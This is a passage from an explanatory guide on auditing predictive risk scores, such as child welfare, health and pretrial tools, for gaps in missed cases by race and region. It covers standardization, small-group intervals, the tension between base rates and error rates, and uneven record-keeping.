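1. Give every row a family number, so that siblings and repeat referrals share one.
2. Draw families at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many families as the original.
3. Compute the false negative rates and the gap in that sample.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps.

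Someone outside the team should also repeat the counts. Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University did this for Los Angeles. They wrote their own code, and their results by race were consistent with the published ones.

### Los Angeles by regional office

The Los Angeles team recorded geography to compare the model's performance between areas, but Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues break down their error rates only by race. The lack of regional rates matters more now than it did in 2021 because the model has spread from its first three regional offices to 16 more, the last of them added in June 2026. The 2026 addendum doesn't give error rates by office or by race.

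The county has published the share of investigated children who were in flagged investigations at each pilot office. Between August 2021 and June 2022, that share was 12.7% in Lancaster, 8.5% in Belvedere and 5.8% in Santa Fe Springs. Calculating false negative rates from these figures would also require knowing how many children each office later placed. If, for illustration, placement rates and precision in both Lancaster and Santa Fe Springs matched the test set averages, the model would have missed about 48% of placements in Lancaster and 76% in Santa Fe Springs. But if placements were much rarer in Santa Fe Springs, there might be no gap.

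Offices also differ in their share of low scores. In the second half of 2025, 51.5% of investigations in Palmdale scored in the bottom half, compared with 64.4% in Santa Clarita. The racial makeup of flagged children varies even more. Black children were 4% of those flagged in one of the three pilot offices and 59% in another, so any difference between offices could easily appear as a difference between races.

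### Race within region

An auditor can calculate the racial gap that the regional differences produce. In this constructed example, two racial groups have 1,000 cases each, and the model misses 40% of cases in the north and 60% in the south for both groups.

| Constructed example | Race A | Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the north | 800 | 200 |
| Missed in the north (40%) | 320 | 80 |
| Cases in the south | 200 | 800 |
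| Missed in the south (60%) | 120 | 480 |
| All missed cases | 440 | 560 |
| Overall false negative rate | 44% | 56% |

The 12-point gap is the product of two differences. The north has 80% of Race A's cases and 20% of Race B's, a difference of 60 percentage points, and the regions' false negative rates differ by 20 points, so the gap is 0.60 × 20 = 12 points.

Comparing only overall rates can also hide a racial gap if the races' cases are distributed differently across regions. Suppose that the model misses 46% of Race A's cases in the north and 66% in the south. For Race B, it misses 34% in the north and 54% in the south. Race A's rate is 12 points higher in both regions. But the model misses a smaller share of both races' cases in the north, where most of Race A's cases are, while most of Race B's are in the south. As a result, both races have an overall rate of 50%.

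For this reason, auditors should compute the rate for each race in each region and then combine the regions with the same weights for every race. This is called standardization. The weight for a region is its share of all cases:

adjusted FNR for a race = sum over regions of (FNR for that race in the region × the region's share of all cases)

In the table above, each region has half of the 2,000 cases, so the adjusted rate is 50% for both races and the gap disappears. In the version with the hidden gap, the adjusted rates are 56% and 44%.

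An auditor should report the overall gap first and the gap adjusted for region next to it. The overall gap matters because a person in Race B is more likely to be missed, even if that person's neighbors of other races are too. The adjusted gap helps the agency decide where to look for the cause. If the gap disappears after adjustment, the agency should find out what is different about the south.

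### Adjusting Scotland's regional gaps

Thoma and colleagues applied the same method on a national scale to SPARRA, the Scottish emergency admission score that family doctors use to choose patients for preventive care. They took the scores of 4.3 million people on May 1, 2016, from a version in use since 2012, and checked who had an emergency admission or died over the next year. They compared 3.57 million urban residents with 713,000 rural ones, and 4.2 million people on the mainland with 80,000 on islands. Neither the urban-rural nor the mainland-island distinction is an input to the score.

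Thoma and colleagues chose the false omission rate as their main measure of missed cases because, as they explain in the study's preprint, a doctor might pass over patients with low scores. At every cut-off, the rate was higher in urban than in rural areas and higher on the mainland than on the islands. Judging by the study's charts, neither gap was more than about one percentage point.

The researchers then adjusted for age, sex and deprivation. They computed the false omission rate for each combination of the three in each area, then averaged the rates, weighting each combination by its share of low-scoring people across Scotland. The urban-rural gap fell to less than half a percentage point. A quarter of urban residents live in the most deprived fifth of neighborhoods, compared with 4.5% of rural residents, and Thoma and colleagues attribute most of the original gap to such differences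 between the urban and rural populations.

The mainland-island gap instead grew, to as much as 1.5 points. Islanders are four years older on average, and low-scoring older people have more unexpected admissions than low-scoring young people. This age difference had probably raised the islands' rate and hidden part of their advantage.

These results don't show in which region SPARRA misses the larger share of admissions, because a region can have a lower false omission rate and still have a higher false negative rate. To check, an auditor can use the researchers' online dashboard of results and their R package, which calculates recall by group.

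They also broke down the misses by cause. Among people who scored below 10% and then had an emergency admission or died, injuries and other external causes were overrepresented in several groups, including men, people under 25 and residents of the most deprived areas. Hospital and prescription records are of little use for predicting events such as car crashes. Respiratory admissions were underrepresented in most groups, which suggests that the score predicts them relatively well. An auditor who finds a regional gap should do the same breakdown, because a region with more accidents will have more misses that no model could have avoided.

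### Checking the race data first

SPARRA's results by ethnicity, however, rely on a classification that can't be right. Thoma and colleagues classified 933,000 people, or 21.8% of their cohort, as non-white. That is more than twice the number in the whole of Scotland, though the cohort covers only about 80% of the population. The 2022 census counted 387,963 non-white people, or 7.13% of the population, according to ScotPHO's *Population composition*. The cohort dates from 2016, and the share was only 4% in 2011 (SCVO's *Scotland’s Census 2022* gives both years).

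A broader definition doesn't explain the figure. National Records of Scotland's *Scotland's Census 2022* puts the share of people with a minority ethnic background, including white minorities, at 12.9%. Administrative records don't necessarily inflate the count either. The same agency's *Administrative data based ethnicity estimates 2022* gives results close to the census, with a slightly lower minority share.

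The study's own description adds to the confusion. It acknowledges that the ethnicity data are hard to interpret, but states that the cohort has a higher ratio of white to non-white people than Scotland as a whole. Its table shows about three white people for each non-white person, and the census shows 13. Public Health Scotland assembled the ethnicity field from several sources, including hospital, vaccination and COVID-19 records, each with its own codes. An error in translating one set of codes could explain the excess. Until someone finds the cause, auditors shouldn't rely on SPARRA's error rates by ethnicity. (The regional results use postcodes and don't have this problem.)

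The Scottish data may also be flawed because some of the ethnicity records date from after the scores. A person who went into hospital during the follow-up year had another chance to have their ethnicity recorded, so people with the event may be more likely to have a known ethnicity than people without it. That would fit the study's finding that SPARRA underestimated risk in both the white and the non-white group, even though it was well calibrated overall. To avoid this problem, an auditor should use only race information that the agency held on the day of the score.

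### When race is missing

In Los Angeles, 5,646 of the 69,403 rows had no race recorded. Another 85 were for Native American children, and the team left out their results because there were so few. By subtraction, these two groups together had about 440 placements, of which the model missed about 250. Both numbers are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

That gives a false negative rate of about 57%, close to the average for all children. If the children with no recorded race belonged to the other groups in the usual proportions, the published gaps would hardly change. In the extreme case where all 250 missed children were Black and all 190 flagged children were White, the false negative rate would be 56% for Black children and 48% for White children, and the gap would reverse. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it shows that leaving race blank in 8% of the rows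 can affect the gap more than sampling error does.

An auditor should report people whose race is missing in a separate row, calculate the highest and lowest false negative rates each group could have depending on those people's race, and then try to find the missing values in other records that predate the score. The auditor should also check the rules for coding race. Los Angeles counts every child with a Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic regardless of race, so a child who is both Black and Hispanic isn't in the Black group.

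### Small groups

The precision of a false negative rate depends on the number of cases in the group, and even very large data sets can have too few. The Veterans Health Administration found this when it audited STORM, a model that scores patients with opioid prescriptions for their risk of serious harm. Since 2018, multidisciplinary teams have had to review the cases of patients at very high risk.

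*Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the audit framework, which the agency started developing in 2019. Clinicians, data scientists and statisticians chose the measures together, and the framework pairs summary statistics with charts that non-specialists can read. It compares false negatives and false positives per true positive, and also false omission rates. The auditors applied it to 4,214,579 patients enrolled in 2014, using outcomes from 2015, and found that performance differed by race and ethnicity.

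They nevertheless had trouble interpreting the results for American Indian, Alaska Native and Asian patients, and for combinations such as Black women. Even in a dataset this large, a small group can have too few cases for a precise estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a group makes up 1% of the 4.2 million patients and that one in 500 of its members has the event. The group would have 84 cases, and a false negative rate of 50% would have an interval of about ±11 points.

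| Cases in the group | 95% interval around a false negative rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 25 | ± 20 points |
| 100 | ± 10 points |
| 400 | ± 5 points |
| 2,500 | ± 2 points |

These widths are for one group's rate. The gap between two groups of equal size has an interval about 1.4 times as wide.

By 2023 the agency was applying the framework to newer data, on outcomes from 2018 and 2019. Another weakness of the first audit was that its deidentified records lacked some of the inputs STORM uses in practice, so it tested a closely related model instead of STORM itself.

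Adding years of data is usually the best remedy if the model and the cut-off haven't changed. An auditor can also rotate the held-out set by splitting the data into four parts, fitting the model on three, testing it on the fourth, and repeating until every person has been tested once. For the Native American children in Los Angeles, this would have raised the number of test rows from 85 to roughly 340. Rotation tests the method of building the model rather than the exact version in use, but it is better than having no result.

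The formula given earlier is unreliable when a group has very few cases. If a model catches all eight cases in a small group, the formula gives a false negative rate of 0% ± 0, which wrongly implies that the model could never miss anyone. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software offers, gives a range of 0% to 32%.

### Pooling small regions

Splitting by race and region at once leaves few cases in each group. If the placements in the Los Angeles test set were spread evenly over the 19 offices, each office would have about 130 for Black children and 49 for White children. The interval for the racial gap in one office would then be ± 16 points, much wider than the county-wide gap of 6.6 points. The three largest racial groups would have 57 separate rates across the offices, and about three of the 57 intervals would miss the true rate by chance alone. The office with the highest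 false negative rate would probably rank there partly by chance.

Standardization helps with the racial gap because it combines the comparisons from all the offices into one figure. For the rate in each office, the usual method is partial pooling, which moves a small region's rate toward the average and leaves a large region's rate almost alone:

pooled rate = w × the region's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate, where w = n / (n + k)

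Here n is the number of cases in the region. The constant k is smaller when the true rates differ more between regions, and a multilevel regression model estimates it from the data. In a constructed example, the average false negative rate is 50% and the true rates typically vary between regions by about 10 points, which makes k about 25. A region where the model missed 8 of 10 cases has a raw rate of 80% and a pooled rate of 59%. A region where it missed 160 of 200 has the same raw rate but a pooled rate of 77%.

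Pooled rates are better than raw rates for ranking regions and deciding where to investigate first. But they can make a small region with a serious problem look ordinary, and small regions may have the worst data. If a region's cases belong mostly to one race, pooling toward an average for all races can also hide a racial gap, so the average should be calculated separately for each race where there are enough cases. The auditor should publish the raw counts next to the pooled rates. Wherever a small region's raw rate is very high, someone should also read the case files, which takes an afternoon for ten files.

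## Separating base rates from model failure

A model can miss a larger share of one group's cases even when it treats everyone the same way. If the event is rarer in that group, or its members' risks are closer together, a larger share of its cases will usually come from people with middling or low scores, and a single cut-off will miss them. Faulty scores or poor data can produce the same gap. These causes need different remedies, so an auditor should find out which one produced the gap before changing the model.

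### Chouldechova's identity

The false negative rate, false positive rate, precision and base rate can't vary independently. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the relationship during the dispute over COMPAS. It follows from counting people in the four cells. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

1. Np people have the event, and the model flags Np × (1 − FNR) of them.
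2. For each correct flag, there are (1 − precision) / precision wrongful flags.
3. The number of wrongful flags is therefore Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − precision) / precision.
4. Dividing this by the N(1 − p) people without the event gives the false positive rate.

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova reports base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. With ProPublica's precision and false negative rates, the formula gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, within a percentage point of the published rates. The first term, p / (1 − p), is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for White defendants. So even with equal precision and false negative rates, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, compared with the actual ratio of 1.9.

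The identity implies that if two groups have different base rates, a model can't have the same precision, false negative rate and false positive rate for both groups. The only exceptions are models whose flags are all correct or all wrong. Choosing another cut-off doesn't help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plots the error rates of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap between the groups remains at every cut-off.

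An agency can still have equal false negative rates across groups, and equal precision as well if it accepts unequal false positive rates. People often misread the result as ruling this out.

The identity concerns precision, which is different from calibration. Precision is the average risk of everyone above the cut-off, so a calibrated model can have higher precision in a group with more people far above it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) uses this difference to show that calibrated scores can produce equal false negative and false positive rates at a single cut-off if the inputs are informative enough, and it constructs such scores from the COMPAS data. Precision then differs between the groups, and the model no longer classifies everyone according to its best estimate of their risk. The method also uses each person's group as an input, which may be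 a legal problem if the groups are racial.

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) measure a model's errors by the average score of people who had the predicted event and the average score of people who didn't. They prove that an imperfect model can equalize only one of these averages between groups while staying calibrated. The best way to equalize one is to pick people at random from the better-served group and replace their scores with the group's average. Pleiss and colleagues call this solution unsatisfactory, since few practitioners would accept randomly replacing scores in health care or criminal justice.

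*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) generalizes these results. It also proves that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, even when base rates are equal, because a model that satisfies every criterion on the list can still violate one that is not on it.

### National cut-off or regional quotas

In this constructed example, a model gives every person in two regions their exact risk, so its scores are calibrated in both.

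| Constructed example | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 50% risk | 200 | 80 |
| People at 20% risk | 400 | 160 |
| People at 5% risk | 400 | 760 |
| All people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases | 200 | 110 |

The agency has 280 places. It could use a national cut-off of 50%, which fills them exactly, or give each region a quota of 140 to fill with its highest-scoring cases.

| Constructed example | National cut-off, A | National cut-off, B | Quotas, A | Quotas, B |
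|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 80 | 140 | 140 |
| Cases caught | 100 | 40 | 70 | 52 |
| False negative rate | 50% | 64% | 65% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 4.5% | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | 50% | 37% |

Under the national cut-off, the model misses a larger share of cases in region B because a smaller share of that region's cases occur among high-risk people. Half of region A's cases come from people at 50% risk, compared with 36% of region B's. People at 5% risk account for 10% of the cases in region A and 35% in region B, and the agency could catch those cases only by flagging everyone.

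Quotas reverse the gap, although nobody's score has changed. Region B fills its extra 60 places with people at 20% risk, while region A leaves out 60 people at 50% risk. This 30-point difference in risk means the agency catches 18 fewer cases (60 × 30%), or 122 instead of 140. An allocation between the two would give equal false negative rates. A regional gap therefore partly reflects how the agency distributes its places, and an auditor should find out the allocation rule before attributing the gap to the model.

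There are still reasons to use quotas. Reviewers work in particular offices, and an agency may be unable to move them to where scores are high. Quotas also offer some protection if the model underestimates risk in one region. If the 60 extra people in region B actually had a risk above 50%, the quotas would catch more cases than the national cut-off. If the scores are accurate, though, the agency will find it hard to explain to someone at 50% risk why the place went to someone at 20% risk across the regional boundary.

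These quotas flag 14% of people in each region, a condition known as statistical parity. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, notes that many legal and professional frameworks adopt this condition because it can be checked without outcome data. Bargh shows how it conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. The paper recommends examining the base rates before enforcing statistical parity, and an agency considering equal quotas should do so.

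Equal base rates don't guarantee equal false negative rates either, because those rates also depend on the spread of risk. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, describe two hypothetical populations in which half of the people have the event and the model is calibrated. The only difference is that the predictor varies half as much in the second population, so more people have risks close to 50%. The AUC is 0.740 in the first population and 0.641 in the second. With a risk cut-off of 70%, the model would miss just under 70% of the cases in the first population and about 93% in the second.

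### The case against comparing error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue from examples like these that error rates are poor measures of fairness. In their view, a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies the same cut-off to everyone, so its fairness depends on how it treats people near the cut-off. Error rates also count people far above and far below the cut-off, so they differ whenever groups have different distributions of risk, even if everyone faces the same cut-off. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

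They illustrate this with arrests for violent offenses in the COMPAS data, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were arrested again. Their model ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants, but a cut-off of 25% gave Black defendants a much higher false positive rate. To equalize the rates with the smallest overall loss, a court would have to lower the cut-off to 17% for White defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, as its discussion of who would be harmed shows.) The court would then detain some White defendants whom it would have released if they were Black.

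A worse model could also close the gap. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the scores of Black defendants less accurate, the false positive rates became equal once AUC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. The Black defendants detained at that point were no longer the riskiest ones.

In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) apply the argument to medical screening, where being flagged helps the patient. Using survey data on about 15,000 US adults, they estimate that 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans have diabetes. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To screen 75% of both groups, doctors would need cut-offs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. They would then skip some Asian patients whose risk is high enough to justify the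 test and test some White patients whose risk is too low.

The expanded version includes a proof that the best cut-off for individuals gives unequal false positive rates for almost any set of group risk distributions. The proposals it criticizes include a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) objects that equalizing false positive rates forces a decision-maker to use different cut-offs for different groups, regardless of the groups' interests. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), a study of 85 people, participants favored equal accuracy when they had no information about differences between groups, but often accepted unequal accuracy as legitimate once they saw such differences. The study was small and didn't ask about missed cases, so it is weak evidence of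 how people would react to a gap in who gets help.

The argument is right that an unequal false negative rate doesn't by itself prove that a model treats a group unfairly, and that forcing the rates to be equal can leave people in both groups worse off. But the gap can still matter. In region B, 70 people who will have the event don't get a place, and if a place would help them, the agency has a good reason to look for them another way.

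### Where the differences in risk come from

Critics reply that base rates aren't neutral facts. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, compares base rates in US youth justice. Among young people assessed with one Florida tool, 40.4% of Black youth and 33.8% of White youth returned to court and had a new offense confirmed. For a Virginia tool, the base rates were 33.0% for Black youth and 19.9% for White youth. Russell attributes such differences to structural racism, including discriminatory housing policy and the policing of Black neighborhoods, and doubts that any computation can make a model fair when the system around it is unfair. Russell also found that many validation studies of these tools don't report base rates by race.

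Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helps produce differences in reoffending, but deny that this makes an estimate of someone's current risk inaccurate. Whether they are right depends on how the discrimination works. If poor housing makes children in one district sicker, they are more likely to go to hospital, and a model that gives them high scores is correct. If the police watch one neighborhood more closely, its residents may be arrested more often for the same behavior, and a model trained on arrests will overstate their risk of offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe such errors in the recorded outcome as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair models.

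The spread of risk within a group depends on what the agency knows about its members. If the inputs contain little information about them, the model gives most of them scores near the group's average. Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a bank could exploit this by scoring applicants only on their zip code. If Black and White applicants in the same zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, but the bank will refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

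A public agency can do the same by accident. Suppose region C has exactly the same people as region A, but the agency has lost the records of a random half of them. The model can only give those 500 people the regional average of 20%. Its scores are still calibrated, but the false negative rate at the 50% cut-off rises from 50% to 75%. The gap between the two regions reflects a difference in the spread of scores, but the lost records caused that difference, so the agency still has something to fix.

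### Telling the explanations apart

Three tests help separate these explanations: calibration by group, the false negative rate expected from each group's scores, and ranking accuracy by group. The table shows their results for the regions above and for two variants of region B in which the scores are wrong. The cut-off is 50% throughout.

| Constructed example | Cases expected | Cases recorded | FNR expected | FNR recorded | AUC |
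|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 200 | 200 | 50% | 50% | 0.76 |
| Region B, accurate scores | 110 | 110 | 64% | 64% | 0.75 |
| Region B, lowest scores too low | 110 | 148 | 64% | 73% | 0.66 |
| Region B, all scores twice too high | 110 | 55 | 64% | 64% | 0.74 |
| Region C, half of the records lost | 200 | 200 | 75% | 75% | 0.66 |

If a model isn't calibrated by group, the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, so a single cut-off sets a different risk threshold for each. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found this in a diabetes model that left out race, where a nominal cut-off of 1.5% corresponded to an actual risk of about 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients. In Allegheny, a score of 20 meant a higher chance of removal for Black children than for White children, so different base rates can't fully explain a gap in false negative rates there.

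The direction of the gap can also help show whether it comes from base rates or model failure. A calibrated model with one cut-off usually has a lower false negative rate in the group with the higher base rate, as COMPAS did, although Russell expects the opposite. An auditor who finds a higher false negative rate in that group should check whether the model scores its members too low.

**The expected false negative rate.** If the scores are accurate, each one is also the number of cases to expect from that person, so the group's scores alone determine the false negative rate it should have:

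expected FNR = sum of scores below the cut-off / sum of all scores

For region B, this rate is (160 × 20% + 760 × 5%) / 110 = 70 / 110, or 64%. In the variant where the lowest scores are too low, 10% of the people scored at 5% have the event. The recorded rate is then 73%, 23 points above region A's. The difference in score distributions accounts for 14 of those points, and the model's errors in region B account for the other 9.

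Sadatsafavi and colleagues developed this idea for the whole ROC curve. In their example with the narrower spread of risk, the expected curve moves with the observed one because the model is still correct. In another population, the predictor is only half as strongly related to the event as the model assumes. Observed AUC again falls to 0.641, but the expected curve does not move, which shows that the drop comes from an error in the model.

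They warn that matching curves aren't enough, and that the auditor must also compare the expected number of cases with the recorded number. In the variant where scores are double what they should be, the expected and recorded false negative rates are both 64%, but the region has 55 cases instead of the expected 110, and the people flagged there have a risk of 25% instead of the predicted 50%.

Some scores, like Allegheny's 1 to 20, are ranks and can't be added up this way. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative that also works for ranks. The auditor weights the whole population so that it has the same mix of scores as the group, computes its false negative rate, and compares that with the group's actual rate. A difference means that the same score corresponds to a different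 risk in the group than in the whole population.

Pfohl and colleagues tested their approach on US census survey data, with one model predicting incomes above $50,000 and another predicting enrollment in public health insurance. Without race as an input, the insurance model's scores meant different things for nearly all racial groups, though the errors were small. In the income model, only the group labeled "Other" had this problem. Adding race as an input didn't solve it, but fitting a separate model for each group did, perhaps because this group was too small to influence a shared model.

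**Ranking accuracy by group.** Region C passes the other two tests because its scores are calibrated. Only its AUC reveals the problem, at 0.66 compared with 0.76 for the same people with full records. Regions A and B have almost the same AUC despite a 14-point gap in false negative rates. Poor ranking can't explain the gap between White and Black children in Los Angeles either, since AUC was highest for White children.

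A low AUC can still mean either that the agency knows too little about the group or that its members have similar risks, as in the second population of Sadatsafavi and colleagues. To tell which, the auditor has to examine the inputs, starting with how many are missing in each group and whether extra data improve the ranking.

Small groups can pass all these tests because they are small. *KAISEN* warns that an audit gives the same clean result whether there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for a disparity to show. With 148 cases, the recorded rate of 73% has an interval of about ±7 points, which just excludes the expected 64%. With 37 cases, the interval would be about ±14 points, which includes 64%, so the auditor would miss the problem.

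All three tests also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose region B's scores match people's real risks, but its offices record only half of the events at every level of risk. The results would be the same as in the row where all scores are twice as high as they should be, and an auditor who trusted the records would reduce accurate scores.

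## When the model's inputs describe some groups and regions worse

In the previous section, Region C lost half of its records, and its false negative rate rose from 50% to 75% although nobody's risk had changed. Data problems are usually less visible. A clinic may never ask a question, a family's earlier contacts may be stored in another county's database, or the same entry may mean different things for different people.

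### How a missing record becomes a missed case

The effect on the score depends on how the database stores the gap. If it marks the entry as missing, the model can give the person roughly the average risk of people with that entry missing. But many administrative databases only record events, so a woman with no recorded hospital stay looks the same whether she never went to hospital or went to one outside the system. The model then treats the lack of a record as a sign of lower risk, and her score may fall below the average.

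In this constructed example, 200 people in each group of 1,000 have had a recent hospital stay, which raises their risk of the event from 10% to 40%. The database holds every stay in group A but only half of those in group B. The agency's cut-off flags everyone with a recorded stay.

| Constructed example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a recorded stay | 200 | 100 |
| Cases among them (caught) | 80 | 40 |
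| People with no recorded stay | 800 | 900 |
| Cases among them (missed) | 80 | 120 |
| Actual risk with no recorded stay | 10% | 13.3% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 75% |

A model fitted to both groups together would give everyone without a recorded stay a risk of 11.8%, which is too high for group A and too low for group B. Adding the group as an input would correct both errors. But the 100 people whose stays are missing would still look like the other 800 in group B, so the false negative rate would still be 75%. The agency could catch them only by finding the missing records or flagging everyone.

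### Unequal recording

Doctors use a family history of colorectal cancer to decide whom to screen earlier or more often, and several studies have found that clinics document it better for White patients. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson tested how this difference affects a risk model in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024). They used survey answers from 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, most of them recruited at community health centers in the southeastern United States. One model predicted cancer within ten years from the inputs of an existing National Institutes of Health tool. A second model added race and let the weight of family history differ between Black and White participants.

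Black participants had slightly more colorectal cancer than White participants (1.5% against 1.3%) but reported less family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%). They also answered "don't know" more often (7.2% against 4.4%). White participants who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of cancer than those who did not, while a reported history made no difference to the odds among Black participants.

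The model without race applied a single weight to everyone and underestimated Black participants' risk. They were 69.1% of the sample but only 66.1% of the people in the top half of predicted risk. Adding race raised that share to 74.4%. If a program offered screening to the top half, adding race would probably lower the false negative rate for Black patients, though Zink and colleagues don't report that rate. Ranking among Black participants barely improved, with AUC rising from 0.608 to 0.611. As in the constructed example, adding race mostly raised the whole group's predicted risk without identifying which members had an undocumented family history.

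Underreporting can't be the whole explanation. If the only problem were that some relatives' cancers went unreported, the Black participants who did report one should still have had a raised risk, like the people in group B with a recorded stay. Some of them may have named the wrong type of cancer, or those who knew their family's history may also have had better access to care. Zink and colleagues accept that other kinds of misreporting may contribute, and their result held when they treated "don't know" as a separate answer. The study is good evidence that the same answer predicts cancer differently in the two groups, but weaker evidence about why.

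Clinics also record information besides family history unevenly. HMP Global Learning Network's *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health Care Experiences Among US Veterans* describes a study in which health care providers knew the medical history of 77.9% of White veterans, 62.0% of Black veterans and 61.1% of Hispanic veterans. White veterans were also more likely to have complete medical records, and this gap was wider outside the Veterans Health Administration.

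### Records held somewhere else

A health system usually records only the care it provides itself. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, measured how much care these records miss in a research network based mainly in Florida. They compared patients' health records with their insurance claims, which also cover visits to other providers. For each patient, they averaged the share of claimed outpatient visits and the share of claimed hospital stays that appeared in the health records. They counted a record as high in continuity if this average was at least 20%. Three-quarters of the 24,043 patients with type 2 diabetes fell below even this low threshold.

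They then fitted models to predict who would get a diabetes diagnosis. The table gives the AUC for each combination of records.

| Records used for fitting | Tested on more complete records | Tested on less complete records |
|---|---|---|
| More complete | 0.901 | 0.569 |
| Less complete | 0.600 | 0.795 |
| All | 0.860 | 0.788 |

Even a model fitted to incomplete records ranked those patients less well than the first model ranked patients with fuller records (0.795 against 0.901). But most of the first model's fall to 0.569 came from applying it to a kind of record that was absent from its fitting data. Fitting a model on all the records avoided nearly all of that extra loss. Developers who clean their data by dropping people with short histories create the same gap in their fitting data.

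In this network, White patients had less complete records than Black or Hispanic patients. About 80% of White patients fell below the 20% mark, compared with 65% of Black patients and 61% of Hispanic patients. The share was highest, at 85%, in the small group labeled "Other". Huang and colleagues suggest that the network's links to claims from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, may explain these differences. But they describe people with incomplete records as predominantly racial and ethnic minorities, which their figures contradict. The paper is an unfinished draft with some dates and numbers left blank. Its stated main concern is the false negative rate, but it reports only false positive rates by race, so readers can't tell which group had more missed cases.

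Something similar may affect STORM, the Veterans Health Administration's opioid risk model. The Incidental Economist's *VHA’s Risk Prediction Model* summarizes a 2023 study of 84,473 veterans whose scores fell between the top 10% and the top 5%. At similar scores, White veterans had more recorded overdoses and other serious events than Black veterans and were more likely to die. White veterans are also more likely to get care outside the agency, so its records may lack some of their warning signs, which would make their scores too low. The study didn't test this explanation.

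Allegheny County's housing model has a safeguard for people with few county records. Since 2020, the county has ranked homeless people for housing services with a score from 1 to 10, based on its data about jail, health care and other services. Staff must also give a short survey to some people, including those whose county ID is less than 90 days old, those who have recently moved to the county, and those fleeing domestic violence, who may have been unable to use services (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*). The county then uses the higher of the two scores.

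People whose records gave them a score of 1 to 3 usually scored higher on the survey. White clients again had less data in their records. After the county introduced the model, 82% of White clients passed the 90-day test, compared with 91% of Black clients. Staff also surveyed White clients about twice as often (24.5% compared with 11.8%).

Taking the higher score should reduce missed cases among people with thin records, but part of the increase in scores comes simply from picking the higher of two numbers. Cheng and colleagues found no correlation between the two scores among people who had both. The higher of two unrelated scores from 1 to 10 averages about 7, compared with 5.5 for one score, so people who take the survey gain an advantage over others with the same risk. The developers checked the survey against the same outcomes as the model, including jail stays and frequent emergency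 room visits, but Cheng and colleagues don't report how often people with a low record score and a high survey score later had these outcomes. The 90-day test is also crude, since someone whose ID dates from a single visit ten years ago would pass it.

Both studies suggest that an auditor shouldn't assume White people have the fullest records. Public databases hold the most information about people who use public services, and may hold almost nothing about newcomers or people who use private services.

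### Age in the veterans' mortality score

An input can be accurate for everyone and still bias a model's predictions if its relationship to risk differs between groups. Age may be such an input in the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which the Veterans Health Administration updates weekly for more than 5 million veterans to predict hospitalization and death. In 2023 List and colleagues reported that age was the most influential input for predicting death within a year. They argued that because Black veterans die younger on average, the model might underestimate Black veterans' risk and overestimate White veterans'.

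They cited an analysis that was then unpublished. An apparent early version had come out as a conference abstract by Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2021), *Improving Racial Equity in the Veterans Health Administration*. No full paper seems to have followed, although NIH RePORTER lists the project, *Racial Bias in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans*, as due to end in January 2025.

The abstract covers 791,438 Black veterans and about 3.5 million White veterans. (It prints the White total as 540,877, without its first digit.) The researchers took each veteran's last score of 2016, used the 80th percentile as the cut-off and checked who died in 2017. The false negative rate was 35.3% for Black veterans and 26.5% for White veterans. The median age was 59 for Black veterans and 67 for White veterans.

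Parikh and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that the score underestimates Black veterans' risk. When they matched veterans on illnesses alone, 2.1% of Black veterans and 3.6% of White veterans died, largely because the matching paired younger Black veterans with older White ones. When they also matched on age, the rates were 2.9% and 3.0%. Black and White veterans of the same age with the same illnesses died at almost the same rate, which suggests that a given age indicates about the same risk in both groups. The gap may therefore come mainly from Black veterans being younger and so having a lower base rate of death.

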